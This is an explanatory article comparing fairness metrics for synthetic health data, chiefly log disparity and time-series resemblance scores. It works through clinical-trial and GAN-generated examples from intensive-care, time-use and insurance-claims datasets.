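# Why fairness metrics for synthetic data can disagree, and how to choose among them

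## Synthetic data, subgroups and what a fairness metric compares

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a model fitted to real ones. A synthetic hospital file has the same columns as the original (age, sex, diagnosis, survival), but no row describes an actual patient. The statistician Donald Rubin proposed synthetic data in 1993 as a way to release census answers without exposing any household.

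A fairness metric for synthetic data measures whether the artificial records represent social groups equally well. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) proposes two such metrics, which can give opposite results for the same dataset. Log disparity compares a group's share of the synthetic data with its share of the real data. Time-series disparity compares how closely the synthetic data follow a group's real pattern over time with how closely they follow everyone else's.

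Health research has a particular need for artificial records because privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union, restrict access to real ones. Both laws allow the release of records without identifying details, but removing those details is slow and expensive, and a leak can bring large penalties. Removing them also loses information. A hospital that replaces exact ages with broad bands, for example, may make the file unsuitable for some analyses. Many papers based on medical records are therefore published without their data, so outsiders can't check them. Researchers could release a synthetic version instead, if it protects the patients and still resembles the original closely enough to be useful. These aims conflict, because a file that repeated the source data (the real records used to build the model) would resemble it perfectly but protect nobody.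 Bhanot and colleagues therefore aim to match the distribution the source data came from, rather than its particular rows.

The fitted model that produces the records is called the generator. One common kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is trained using two neural networks. The first turns random numbers into records. The second receives a mixture of real and generated records and scores each one for how real it looks. Training repeatedly adjusts the second network so that its scores better separate real records from generated ones, and adjusts the first so that its records score higher. When the scores no longer separate the two kinds well, the first network can serve as the generator. HealthGAN, which produced all the synthetic data in the 2021 article, uses a variant called the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. In this variant, the gap between the average scores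 of real and generated records estimates how far apart the two distributions are, and the penalty keeps the scores from changing too steeply between similar records. The procedure treats sex and race like any other column.

### Three datasets

Bhanot and colleagues applied their metrics to three pairs of real and synthetic files from earlier studies, and these files recur throughout the debate about the metrics.

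MIMIC-III contains intensive-care records for more than 40,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Researchers can obtain it with approval. The synthetic version imitates an extract built to repeat an older study of race and death within 30 days. Each row gives the patient's race (White, Black, Asian, Other or Unknown), gender, one of four age bands, and whether the patient died. The analysis treats the extract as a plain table, with no time series.

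The American Time Use Survey, or ATUS, asks people in the United States how they spent a day. From it an earlier team derived a file of more than 30,000 people with the number of minutes each slept in every hour of a 30-hour stretch, along with gender, seven age groups, the month and the day of the week. Sleep differs a good deal by age. In the real data the average for people aged 15 to 24 moves between about 11.5 and 14.5 hours and rises at weekends, while the average for people aged 75 and over stays between about 11.5 and 12.5 hours. (The totals look high, probably because each record spans 30 hours and can take in parts of two nights.)

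The largest file contains insurance claims for more than 280,000 children, some with autism spectrum disorder and others without it as controls. It covers seven kinds of condition, including seizures, sleep disorders and developmental delays, over five years. Each child has one series per kind of condition, with ten values that show whether the child had a diagnosis of that kind (1) or not (0) in each six-month period. The protected attributes are gender and race. The real claims are kept in a secure environment run by OptumLabs, a health-data company, so few outsiders could repeat this part of the work. The researchers took out only the synthetic model and the summary statistics needed to compute the metric.

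All three synthetic files come from HealthGAN. Their faults are good evidence that such faults occur in published data, but weak evidence of how often other generators produce them.

### How a good overall match hides a bad one

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, across which people want fairness. A subgroup is the set of people who share one value of a protected attribute, or a combination of values, such as women or Black women aged 66 to 80. The five categories of race, two of gender and four of age in the intensive-care extract already make 89 subgroups, counting every single value and every combination. Some of these will hold few patients.

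Overall quality checks can miss large errors in small subgroups. Take an invented file of 10,000 patients, 500 of whom belong to a minority. Diabetes affects 30 percent of the minority and 10 percent of everyone else, so 1,100 patients have it, or 11 percent of the file. Suppose a generator reproduces the majority perfectly but gives the minority the same 10 percent rate. The synthetic file then shows diabetes in 10 percent of all patients. That is an overall error of one percentage point, which an analyst would probably accept, but the minority's rate is 20 points too low and two-thirds of its diabetes cases are missing.

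A subgroup's error shifts the overall average by the size of the error times the subgroup's share of the records, here 20 points times 0.05, or one point. If the subgroup made up one percent of the records, a 50-point error in its rate would shift the average by half a point.

The same weighting affects training. Where training averages over all records, 500 rows in 10,000 contribute about a twentieth of what the model learns from, so an error confined to them raises the average error only slightly. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of record in the source data, and a rare kind can disappear. Privacy protection may make this worse. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can influence the output, and Bhanot and colleagues cite earlier work in which models built on data with that protection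 showed larger disparities between groups.

### Shares, odds and resemblance scores

A subgroup's share is the proportion of a dataset's records that belong to it. Log disparity instead uses the odds, which are the share p divided by 1 minus p. The real ATUS file has 13,135 men and 17,391 women. The men's share is 13,135 out of 30,526, or about 0.430, and their odds are 0.430 divided by 0.570, or about 0.755, which is also the number of men divided by the number of women. The synthetic file closely matches this split, with 12,806 men and 17,194 women, giving a share of about 0.427 and odds of about 0.745.

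When a subgroup is rare, its odds nearly equal its share. For example, a share of 2 percent gives odds of 0.0204. The difference increases as the subgroup grows, with odds of 1 at a share of 50 percent and 9 at a share of 90 percent.

Counting records doesn't measure what they contain. That requires a resemblance score, a number for how closely a synthetic series or distribution matches the real one. The correlation between two lines on a chart is one of many such scores. Each score detects some kinds of error but not others. For example, correlation doesn't change if every value in the synthetic series is one hour too high.

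### The 80 percent rule and disparate impact

Both metrics come from a rule of thumb in American employment law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and three other federal bodies issued it in their guidelines on how employers select staff. The rule compares selection rates, the fraction of each group's applicants who are hired or promoted. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. For example, an employer who hires 30 of 60 men and 14 of 40 women has selection rates of 50 and 35 percent. The ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.80.

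The guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance. Even when the ratio is low, the employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job.

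The legal standing of the rule is now in doubt. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel of the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The EEOC plans to withdraw them. Its timetable, as reported in the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The civil rights statute behind the guidelines, which allows claims over unequal effects, remains in force. The figure of 0.8 never had legal force for synthetic data, and the arithmetic there is unchanged, but the figure is now harder to defend by pointing to the law.

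Machine-learning researchers took over the ratio under the name disparate impact, a legal term for a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one group. They apply it to a classifier, a model that sorts people into a favourable and an unfavourable class. The measure is

P(favourable prediction | in the subgroup) ÷ P(favourable prediction | outside the subgroup),

and the usual requirement is that it be at least 0.8.

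The EEOC's rule compares each group with the most successful group, while the machine-learning version compares it with everyone else combined. The difference hardly matters with two groups, but with three it can reverse the result. Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 applicants from group A, 160 of 400 from group B and 36 of 100 from group C. Group C's rate of 36 percent is only 0.60 of group A's, so the hiring fails the EEOC's rule. The employer hired 220 of the 500 applicants outside group C, or 44 percent. Group C's rate is 0.82 of that figure, so the same hiring passes the machine-learning version.

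Bhanot and colleagues adapt fairness metrics for classifiers to synthetic data by treating presence in the dataset as the favourable outcome. Miao Qi and colleagues had already done this for clinical trials, where the worry is that participants don't resemble the people who will take the drug. Log disparity applies the idea to synthetic records. Time-series disparity keeps the ratio between a subgroup and everyone else but uses resemblance scores instead of selection rates.

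### What a metric can compare

People use the word "fairness" for several different properties of a synthetic dataset. One is how many members of each group it contains, which an analyst can count without considering what the records are for. This count matters most when a group is nearly absent, because an analyst can learn little about a group from so few records.

A synthetic dataset can include the right number of people from each group and still misrepresent them, so a metric may also measure how accurately the data describes each group. In the invented diabetes example, both versions contain 500 minority patients, but the synthetic version describes them inaccurately. A dataset can also be accurate about a group in some ways and not others. A generator may reproduce how long older people sleep on average but not when they sleep, or reproduce each column correctly within a group but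 lose the link between a diagnosis and death.

Fairness also depends on what happens to each group when someone uses the data, often to train or test a predictive model (a downstream model). For example, one can check whether a model of the risk of death, trained on synthetic patients, is as accurate for real Black patients as for real White ones. The result applies only to that task, because the same file might work well for predicting death and badly for predicting length of stay. Privacy matters too, since a release could expose the members of a small group more than others. Bhanot and colleagues identify fairness in utility and fairness in privacy as separate needs but leave both to later work, and their two metrics measure only resemblance.

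Every one of these checks also needs reference data to compare the synthetic data with. The source data are the obvious choice, but they may be unrepresentative themselves. Women make up 57 percent of both the real and the synthetic ATUS files, but only about half of the American population. MIMIC-III covers patients at a single Boston hospital, so even a perfect synthetic copy would represent intensive care in Texas poorly. For clinical trials, Qi and colleagues used the treatment's target population as the reference. Researchers who compare synthetic data with their source have chosen a different reference, often without saying so.

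A synthetic dataset can pass a metric for one of these questions and fail a metric for another, even when both calculations are correct. The user then has to decide which failure matters for their work.

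## The case for comparing each group's share

The simplest view of fairness in synthetic data is that each subgroup should make up the same share of the synthetic records as of the real ones. If 8 percent of the real patients are Black women, about 8 percent of the synthetic patients should be too. Log disparity measures how far the synthetic shares are from the real ones. The metric comes from research on clinical trials, where underrepresentation matters because a trial with few women, for example, gives doctors little evidence about how a treatment works in women.

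### Trial enrolment as a classification decision

*Quantifying representativeness in randomized clinical trials using machine learning fairness metrics* (Qi, Cahan and colleagues, 2021) treats trial enrolment as a classifier's decision. The classifier takes in everyone with the disease and outputs 1 for people who join the trial and 0 for people who don't. An ideal trial enrols people at random from the target population (the people the results should apply to), so belonging to a subgroup doesn't affect anyone's chance of joining. Fairness metrics for classifiers can then measure how far a real trial is from this ideal.

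One such metric is disparate impact, the ratio of a subgroup's selection rate to everyone else's. In a trial, the selection rate is the enrolment fraction, the number of participants from a group divided by the number of patients in that group. Enrolment fractions are awkward to use because they are tiny and computing them requires an estimate of how many people have the disease. Qi and colleagues proved that disparate impact can be computed from shares alone, because it equals the subgroup's odds in the trial divided by its odds in the target population. Log disparity is the logarithm of disparate impact. It is 0 when the shares match, negative when the trial has too few members of the subgroup and positive when it has too many.

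Their figures for ACCORD, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes, make the claim easy to check. Women made up 38.6 percent of the participants but 44.5 percent of Americans with the disease. Suppose a million people have the disease and 10,000 of them join. Then 3,860 of the 445,000 women join, or 0.867 percent, and 6,140 of the 555,000 men, or 1.106 percent. The ratio of these fractions is 0.784. The odds give the same answer without the population total: 0.629 in the trial divided by 0.802 in the population is also 0.784. Its natural logarithm is −0.24. (Qi and colleagues list −0.25, presumably from unrounded shares.)

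The analysis used population figures from a national health survey and also covered two trials of treatments for high blood pressure, ALLHAT and SPRINT. Women had a log disparity of −0.21 in ALLHAT and −0.68 in SPRINT, where their odds were about half what they should have been. Black participants were over-represented in all three trials. Neither blood-pressure trial included adults under 40, which gives a log disparity of minus infinity. Some gaps result from a trial's entry rules rather than failed recruitment. For example, SPRINT excluded people with a systolic blood pressure below 130.

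The odds ratio puts large and small groups on one scale. Women were 44.5 percent of the diabetic population, while Hispanic women over 64 with a high-school degree were 0.6 percent. A shortfall of half a percentage point would hardly matter for women as a whole, but it would remove most of the smaller group.

Qi and colleagues derived another metric, normalized parity, from a fairness rule called equal opportunity. That rule requires a classifier to pick out the same fraction of the truly positive cases in every group. For a trial, it reduces to an expression that includes the fraction of the population who enrol. Because that fraction is tiny and not very informative, they dropped it, which leaves

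(share in trial − share in population) ÷ [share in population × (1 − share in population)].

For women in ACCORD, normalized parity is −0.059 divided by 0.247, or −0.24, almost the same as their log disparity. The two metrics are close whenever the shares differ only a little. They differ most for groups with no participants. If such a group makes up 2 percent of the population, its normalized parity is −1.02 but its log disparity is minus infinity. An infinite value is harder to overlook, but also harder to plot or average.

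### From disparate impact to log disparity

Bhanot and colleagues carried only log disparity over to synthetic data. They replaced "joins the trial" with "appears in the synthetic data" and used the source data as the reference. Write G for membership of the subgroup, S for presence in the synthetic data and R for presence in the real data. Disparate impact is then

P(S | G) ÷ P(S | not G).

Nobody can count these probabilities directly, because there is no list of the people who could have appeared in the synthetic file but didn't. Bayes' rule rewrites them in terms of shares:

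P(S | G) = P(G | S) × P(S) ÷ P(G)

P(S | not G) = P(not G | S) × P(S) ÷ P(not G)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(S) and leaves

[P(G | S) ÷ P(not G | S)] × [P(not G) ÷ P(G)].

The left bracket is the subgroup's odds in the synthetic data. The right bracket is 1 divided by the subgroup's odds in the whole pool of people who could have appeared. The derivation so far is algebra and doesn't require assuming independence.

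The next step does need one. Bhanot and colleagues don't observe the pool, so they assume that the real data came from it without regard to subgroup, or in symbols that R is independent of G. Then P(G) equals P(G | R), the subgroup's share of the real data, and the expression becomes

odds of G in the synthetic data ÷ odds of G in the real data.

They state one more assumption, that the real and synthetic samples are independent of each other, but this proof never uses it. Qi and colleagues use the matching assumption to derive normalized parity, where it lets them ignore whether a person would also have entered the ideal trial. (Strictly, that step needs independence within each subgroup.)

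The assumption about the pool is harder to justify for synthetic data than for trials. Qi and colleagues had a national survey that estimated each group's share of the target population, so they could use those shares in the formula. Patients at one Boston hospital, by contrast, are not a random sample of any wider population. Suppose women are 50 percent of the pool, 40 percent of the source data and 40 percent of the synthetic data. Log disparity is 0, but the disparate impact relative to the pool is 0.67, well below 0.8. The odds ratio still correctly compares the synthetic file with its source, but it no longer equals the disparate impact that justified the metric.

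Taking the logarithm makes the metric symmetric. Swapping a subgroup with everyone outside it inverts both odds, which inverts their ratio and changes the sign of its logarithm. Men therefore score 0.25, 0.21 and 0.68 in the three trials, the negatives of the women's values. With five categories of race, the negative of the value for Black patients is the value for all other patients combined, not the value for White patients.

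The sign depends on which dataset's odds are in the numerator. Bhanot and colleagues' main definition and theorem divide the synthetic odds by the real odds, which matches their color labels, but a later equation divides the real odds by the synthetic odds. This looks like a slip, since the later equation is supposed to follow from the theorem, but a programmer who copied it would report every under-represented group as over-represented.

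In the American Time Use Survey, for example, the men's odds are 0.755 in the source data and 0.745 in the synthetic file. The ratio of these odds is about 0.986, so the log disparity is about −0.014 for men and 0.014 for women. By this measure, the generator reproduced the balance of the sexes almost perfectly.

### What wrong shares do to an analysis

A synthetic file with the wrong group shares can mislead even if it describes every group perfectly. Suppose 10 percent of one group and 20 percent of another die, and each group makes up half of the real patients. The overall death rate is 15 percent. If the synthetic file contains four times as many people from the lower-rate group as from the other, its overall death rate is 12 percent, although the rates within the groups are right. The imbalance also affects a predictive model trained on the file, because the smaller group's records have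 less influence on the training.

*Bt-GAN* (2024) describes a health-record generator that addresses thin coverage directly by being forced to learn from the underrepresented parts of the data. In experiments on MIMIC-III, the generator improved fairness significantly while reaching state-of-the-art accuracy. This fits the share view but doesn't prove it, since such training can improve how well the generator describes a small group as well as how many of the group's records appear.

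When every column in a table is categorical, comparing the share of records in each combination of categories checks the whole distribution. In the intensive-care extract, race, gender, age and survival together place every patient in one of 80 cells (5 × 2 × 4 × 2). If all 80 shares are right, then so are the death rate of every group, the age profile of every race and any other statistic calculated from those shares.

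This stops working as columns are added. Ten more yes-or-no columns would produce 81,920 cells, more than the number of patients in MIMIC-III, and most of them would be empty. A column of exact measurements must be divided into bands before it has any cells to compare. In practice, analysts compare the shares of a few protected attributes and perhaps an outcome, which leaves most of the file unchecked.

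Wrong shares are also fairly easy to repair. An analyst who knows the real shares can give each synthetic record a weight equal to its group's real share divided by its synthetic share. In the example above, this brings the death rate back to 15 percent. Weighting can't restore a group that is missing, and it makes estimates less stable when a few records represent many people. But a publisher can prevent much of the harm by releasing the real shares along with the file.

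A group's share is easy to repair, but someone can correct it without improving the data. A developer could copy the records of Black patients until their share matched, which would raise their log disparity from its negative value to 0 without adding any information about them. Sanyi, Byiringiro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Representativeness in Clinical Trials* that researchers may similarly game their recruitment to meet numerical targets. They still recommend a ratio of shares, the participation-to-prevalence ratio, to anyone who wants a single number for a disease whose patient population is well known. For more detail, they suggest enrolment fractions together with the demographics of everyone the researchers approached.

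### What the intensive-care counts revealed

The MIMIC-III case study is the best evidence that comparing groups' shares finds real faults. Bhanot and colleagues first compared 13 subgroups, each defined by race, gender, age or survival alone. White and Asian patients were highly over-represented in the synthetic file, which the study defines as having odds more than 1.25 times those in the real file. Black patients and patients who died within 30 days were highly under-represented, with odds less than 0.8 times the real ones. Because deaths were under-represented, the synthetic intensive-care unit looked safer than the real one.

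Combining the attributes showed which groups were misrepresented. Among White patients, men aged 81 and over were highly over-represented. Asian survivors were over-represented in every age band except 66 to 80. Black patients were highly under-represented in every band up to age 80, and Bhanot and colleagues single out the under-representation of Black women aged 66 to 80 who died as a clear violation of fairness. Comparing only the overall numbers of men and women, or only the age bands, would not have revealed these errors.

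The error matters because of what the file is for. It imitates data from a study by Mundkur, Callaghan and colleagues, in *Use of Electronic Health Record Data to Evaluate the Impact of Race*, which found that Black patients had 0.62 times the odds of death of White patients, and Asian patients 0.64 times. In its simplest form, the odds ratio for Black patients is

(Black deaths × White survivors) ÷ (Black survivors × White deaths).

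If a generator loses 30 percent of the deaths in both groups, the loss cancels and the odds ratio stays at 0.62. If it loses 30 percent of the Black deaths and no others, the ratio drops to 0.43, which exaggerates the difference between the races. According to Bhanot and colleagues, earlier researchers had reproduced the study's results with the synthetic file, so the errors in its shares may have largely cancelled in that analysis. They wouldn't cancel for someone estimating the death rate itself or studying the Black patients who died.

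An outsider can't easily repeat the comparison. RPI's public repository, *SyntheticDataFairness*, has the real and synthetic files for the time-use survey but only the synthetic file for MIMIC-III, because access to the real records requires permission. The repository does include the computed log disparities.

HealthGAN made both of these files, but other methods also shift shares. *Medical data sharing and synthetic clinical data generation* compares five synthetic versions of one clinical dataset, using standardized differences (the gap between two shares or averages divided by a standard deviation). Race differed from the original by a medium amount, 0.2 or more, in two of the five versions. Gender did too in one of those two, the version whose records had been deliberately distorted the most. That version still scored above 0.8 on the overall quality reports, so a user who read only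 those reports would have had little reason to look at race or gender.

### Where to draw the line

A log disparity is hard to interpret without a cut-off, and the two research articles chose different ones. Qi and colleagues call a group under-represented when its odds fall below 0.8 times the reference odds, and highly under-represented below 0.6. Bhanot and colleagues raised these cut-offs to 0.9 and 0.8. The cut-offs for over-representation are the reciprocals, which makes them symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so 0.8 corresponds to 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25.

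| Odds ratio | Log disparity | Label with cut-offs 0.8 and 0.6 | Label with cut-offs 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.60 | below −0.51 | highly under-represented | highly under-represented |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | −0.51 to −0.22 | under-represented | highly under-represented |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | −0.22 to −0.11 | adequate | under-represented |
| 0.90 to 1.11 | −0.11 to 0.11 | adequate | adequate |
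| 1.11 to 1.25 | 0.11 to 0.22 | adequate | over-represented |
| 1.25 to 1.67 | 0.22 to 0.51 | over-represented | highly over-represented |
| above 1.67 | above 0.51 | highly over-represented | highly over-represented |

The choice of cut-offs changes how groups in real datasets are labelled. Women in ALLHAT, with a log disparity of −0.21, count as adequately represented under the older cut-offs but under-represented under the newer ones. Women in ACCORD go from under-represented to highly under-represented. Some groups labelled "highly under-represented" in the MIMIC-III case study would also have received a milder label if Bhanot and colleagues had kept the older cut-offs.

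Bhanot and colleagues justify the stricter limits by saying that health data follow patients over time, so earlier events may influence later ones. This is a weak reason to apply the limits to the intensive-care extract, which has no time series. A better reason is that a developer can usually adjust a generator to produce more records of a given kind, whereas a trial has to find volunteers. Neither argument justifies 0.9 specifically. Both teams let users set their own cut-offs, so a label means little unless the cut-offs are reported with it.

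### Different ratios under the same name

Some later researchers replaced the odds with plain proportions. *MedEqualizer* (Salarian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for adding records of small groups before a generator is trained, defines log disparity as the logarithm of the ratio of a subgroup's synthetic share to its real share. It keeps the cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.8. Using shares instead of odds makes almost no difference for a small group, because its odds and share are nearly equal, but it can change the result completely for a large group.

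If a group makes up 70 percent of the real records and 75 percent of the synthetic ones, the ratio of proportions is 0.75 divided by 0.70, or 1.07, which counts as adequate. The odds rise from 2.33 to 3, a ratio of 1.29, which counts as highly over-represented. In the MIMIC-III cohort that Salarian and colleagues used, 71.2 percent of patients are White. White patients become highly over-represented by odds once their synthetic share passes 75.6 percent, but by proportions only above 89 percent. If a group already has more than 80 percent of the real records, no synthetic file can make it highly over-represented by proportions, because even a share of 100 percent gives a ratio below 1.25.

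In a real example from a large health system in the American Midwest, *A novel approach to assessing disparity in representativeness of clinical trial participants* (Rivelli, Lefaiver and colleagues, 2024) compares 4,537 trial participants with 195,726 patients of the doctors who ran the trials. The paper cites Qi and colleagues and describes its measure, the participation incidence ratio, as mirroring disparate impact, but the measure is a ratio of proportions with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. White patients made up 80.1 percent of participants and 75.7 percent of the patient population. The ratio of proportions is therefore 1.06, which is within the limits, while the odds ratio is 1.29, which is outside them.

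The same figures show why odds are better than proportions for testing fairness. People who weren't White made up 19.9 percent of the participants and 24.3 percent of the patients. By proportions, their ratio is 0.82 and the White group's is 1.06, so the same imbalance looks serious for one group and trivial for the other. The odds ratios are 0.78 and 1.29, which are reciprocals, and both fall outside the limits. Rivelli and colleagues noticed the imbalance from the plain difference of 4.3 percentage points instead.

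Proportions are easier to explain. If a group's share of the records rises from 70 to 75 percent, "seven percent more than expected" is clearer to most people than a ratio of odds, and a reader may find it strange to call the group highly over-represented. The label makes more sense given that everyone else's share has fallen from 30 to 25 percent, a loss of one sixth.

The name "log disparity" is also used for scores on other scales. *Benchmarking Clinical Trial Diversity*, by Benedum, Griffith and colleagues, applied log disparity to the eligibility rules of nine lung cancer trials and reported scores from 37 to 201 percent, with limits of 95 and 105 percent. These scores are presumably ratios without the logarithm taken, since equal representation would be 0 on a log scale, not 100 percent. Two published log disparities are comparable only if both come from odds or both from proportions,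 and if both are on the same scale.

### Separating errors from chance

A synthetic file is a random draw from its generator, so its shares would vary a little even if the generator were perfect. Bhanot and colleagues therefore test whether each difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Their two-proportion test computes

z = (pₛ − pᵣ) ÷ √[p(1 − p)/nₛ + p(1 − p)/nᵣ],

where pₛ and pᵣ are the subgroup's shares of the synthetic and real data, nₛ and nᵣ are the numbers of records, and p is the share when both files are combined. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a chance difference. If the two files were independent samples with the same underlying share, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time. For very small counts, Bhanot and colleagues use Fisher's exact test instead, which doesn't rely on this approximation.

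For men in the time-use survey, z is about −0.85. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time, so there is no sign of a fault in the generator.

Small groups are harder to judge. Suppose a subgroup has 50 of 10,000 real records and 38 of 10,000 synthetic ones. Its odds ratio is 0.76, so the stricter cut-offs class it as highly under-represented. But z is only −1.28, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. If both files had ten times as many records and the shares stayed the same, z would be −4.05, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

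Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If nothing were wrong, testing all 89 subgroups of race, gender and age at the usual 5 percent level would produce four or five on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the p-values (the probabilities of a difference at least as large by chance) from smallest to largest. Each p-value's threshold is 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. The procedure finds the last p-value that meets its threshold, then flags that group and every group earlier in the list.

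For example, five tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags the groups with the three smallest values but not the group at 0.041, which a single test at the 5 percent level would flag.

Both Qi and colleagues and Bhanot and colleagues run the test before they apply the cut-offs, and treat a group as fairly represented if its difference is not significant. This protects large groups better than small ones. The subgroup of 50 would have to fall to 32 before a single test flagged it. If it were the only one of 89 subgroups with a low p-value, it would have to fall to 20, a loss of 60 percent, for the difference to remain significant after the correction. So the groups that most need protection can lose the largest share of their records before the test detects a problem. In a very large file, even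 a trivial difference can be significant. With a million records in each file, a rise from 50 to 50.2 percent gives a z of 2.83, although the odds ratio is only 1.008.

The two-proportion test is also too lenient. It assumes that the real and synthetic files are independent samples, but the generator learned its shares from the real file. When testing whether the generator reproduces that file, the real share is fixed and only the synthetic share varies. A one-proportion test, which Qi and colleagues used for trials, is therefore a better fit. It changes z from −1.28 to −1.70 for the subgroup that fell from 50 to 38, and from −0.85 to −1.20 for men in the time-use survey. Neither result becomes significant, but a borderline one could.

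Some developers already test against a fixed target. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* reports an audit of 50,000 generated records that were meant to contain equal numbers of each sex, age group and ethnicity. Women made up 50.3 percent, and a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, found no significant departure for any of the three attributes. This is good evidence of balance because the file is large and the shares are close to the target. A non-significant result would be much weaker evidence for a subgroup of 50, where the test would miss most moderate errors.

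Anyone who has the generator can get a clearer answer by drawing more records. If a draw of 100,000 contained 380 members of the subgroup instead of the expected 500, the one-proportion z would be −5.4, and the generator would almost certainly be at fault. People who receive only the released file can't do this, but the cause matters less to them than the shortage. They have 38 records of the group to work with instead of the expected 50, whether the generator is faulty or the draw was unlucky.

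## The case for comparing each group's patterns over time

The main argument against relying on shares is that a correct count is of little use if the group's records are wrong. As an extreme example, shuffling every column of a real dataset except sex and age leaves the counts unchanged, so log disparity is exactly 0 for every combination of sex and age. But each person now has somebody else's sleep times and diagnoses, and any difference between old and young people disappears. An analyst studying sleep in old age would get the wrong answer from this file.

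Errors like this are also harder to repair than wrong shares. An analyst can use weights to correct a group's share if the publisher releases the real share, but correcting a group's sleep pattern requires knowing the real pattern, which is usually what the analyst hoped to learn from the file.

Health records often follow the same people for years, so much of what they record is about timing, such as when a condition appears and how long it lasts. Checks that ignore time can miss serious faults. In *Seq2Synth*, Kwon, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested eight generators on datasets of repeated records, such as shop sales and loan histories. Some generators matched the pooled columns almost perfectly but produced duplicate timestamps or left gaps in the sequences. Ranking the generators by how well they reproduced changes within each sequence, instead of by how well they matched the pooled columns,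 reversed the order of 30 percent of pairs.

Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, found a related fault in synthetic study logs for four cohorts of Japanese lower-secondary pupils. For each week, they linked pupils with similar study times and counted the resulting clusters. The average number of clusters was about right in two of the four cohorts, but in all four, the number varied over the term 2.6 to 4.9 times as much in the real data as in the synthetic data. Such faults can mislead researchers. In an earlier pilot on the platform that supplied the logs, the real data confirmed, on average, only 36 percent of researchers' findings from synthetic data.

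Neither study looked at subgroups. Doing so requires a score for how well a synthetic curve matches a real one, and a way to compare that score across groups.

### Four scores for a pair of curves

Researchers often plot a group's average over time in the real and synthetic data and judge the match by eye. *Quantifying Resemblance of Synthetic Medical Time-Series* (Bhanot, Dash and colleagues, 2021) proposes four less subjective resemblance scores, each with a maximum of 1 for a perfect match. In the formulas below, xₖ is the real value at time k, yₖ is the synthetic value, and n is the number of time points.

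Root mean square error is the typical gap between the two curves:

√[Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² ÷ n].

A perfect match has an error of 0, so the paper converts an error e into a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e).

Rescaled correlation starts from Pearson's correlation r, the covariance of the two series divided by the product of their standard deviations. This is 1 when the series rise and fall in proportion and −1 when one is an inverted copy of the other. The score is

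(r + 1) ÷ 2.

Directional symmetry ignores the size of each change and looks only at its direction. A step from one time point to the next counts as a match if

(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) × (yₖ₊₁ − yₖ) ≥ 0,

and the score is the number of matches divided by n − 1, the number of steps.

Short time-series distance compares the size of the steps as well. For equally spaced points it is

√Σ[(yₖ₊₁ − yₖ) − (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)]²,

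which the paper converts to a score in the same way as the root mean square error.

An invented example shows how the scores differ. Suppose a group's real average sleep from Monday to Sunday is 8.0, 8.2, 8.1, 8.3, 8.2, 9.0 and 9.4 hours. One synthetic version is an hour too high every day. A second, with 8.2, 8.1, 8.3, 8.2, 8.3, 8.9 and 9.2 hours, reverses the small weekday changes but keeps the weekend rise. A third is flat at the weekly average of 8.46 hours.

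| Synthetic version | Root mean square error score | Rescaled correlation | Directional symmetry | Short time-series score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour too high | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weekday changes reversed | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Flat | 0.67 | undefined | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The flat version has no pattern but gets a perfect score for directional symmetry, because a step of zero never counts as a step in the wrong direction. Its correlation is undefined because its standard deviation is 0.

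Two of the scores also depend on the unit of measurement. If the same sleep times are recorded in minutes rather than hours, the version that is an hour too high has an error of 60 instead of 1, and its score drops from 0.50 to 0.016. This may be why every method in the conference paper scored badly on short time-series distance for the time-use data.

### What shuffled data revealed

A score of 0.8 means little without other scores to compare it with. Bhanot, Dash and colleagues therefore scored three baseline files alongside the output of HealthGAN. They made the first by bootstrapping, which means drawing records at random from the real file, with replacement, until the new file is as large as the original. This preserves nearly every pattern, but the file consists of real patients' records, so nobody could release it. They made the other two by shuffling values within each column, 10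 percent of them in one file and 90 percent in the other.

Shuffling leaves the average and spread of every column unchanged, but it weakens the links between columns. If the shuffled values are chosen independently in each column, about 81 percent of records in the lightly shuffled file keep both their original age group and their original value in any one other column (0.9 × 0.9). In the heavily shuffled file, only about 1 percent do (0.1 × 0.1), so differences between age groups almost vanish.

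For the time-use survey, the scores ranked the files in the expected order. The bootstrapped and lightly shuffled files did best, HealthGAN's file followed the real trends less closely, and the heavily shuffled file did worst. Checking each column separately could not have distinguished the two shuffled files.

In the autism claims data, Bhanot, Dash and colleagues compared how common sleep disorders were in each racial group over five years. Surprisingly, the file with 90 percent of its values shuffled scored well on all four measures. HealthGAN's file scored well on three but had the lowest directional symmetry of the four files.

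The paper's explanation is that the data are sparse and the racial groups follow the same general trend. Shuffling gives every group roughly the overall average, which is close to what each group already had. Sparse data can also produce good error scores even when the relative error is large. If 1 percent of real children and 2 percent of synthetic children have a diagnosis in every period, the root mean square error is 0.01 and the score is 0.99, although the synthetic rate is twice the real one.

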